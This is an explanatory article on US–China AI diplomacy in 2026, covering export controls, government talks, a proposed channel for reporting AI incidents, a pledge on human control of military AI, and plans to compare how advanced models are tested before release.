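The Trump administration's approach is closer to keeping a permanent lead, which requires neither China's consent nor foreign inspectors. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety, and no American law requires companies to do that. If companies use the lead to go faster, export controls will have kept America ahead without making the race less dangerous.

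### Where the US–China talks stand

At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Teams from both countries held a first round in September, alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

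The channel is still mostly an intention. In mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and California's usual 15-day deadline would be far too slow for a hotline.

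Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi had already made a narrower agreement with President Biden that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

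The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government seems to have announced a result. Before the talks, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests falls far short of limiting training, and McGuire thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Still, shared testing methods would be useful groundwork, because two countries can't verify a capability limit unless they measure capability the same way.
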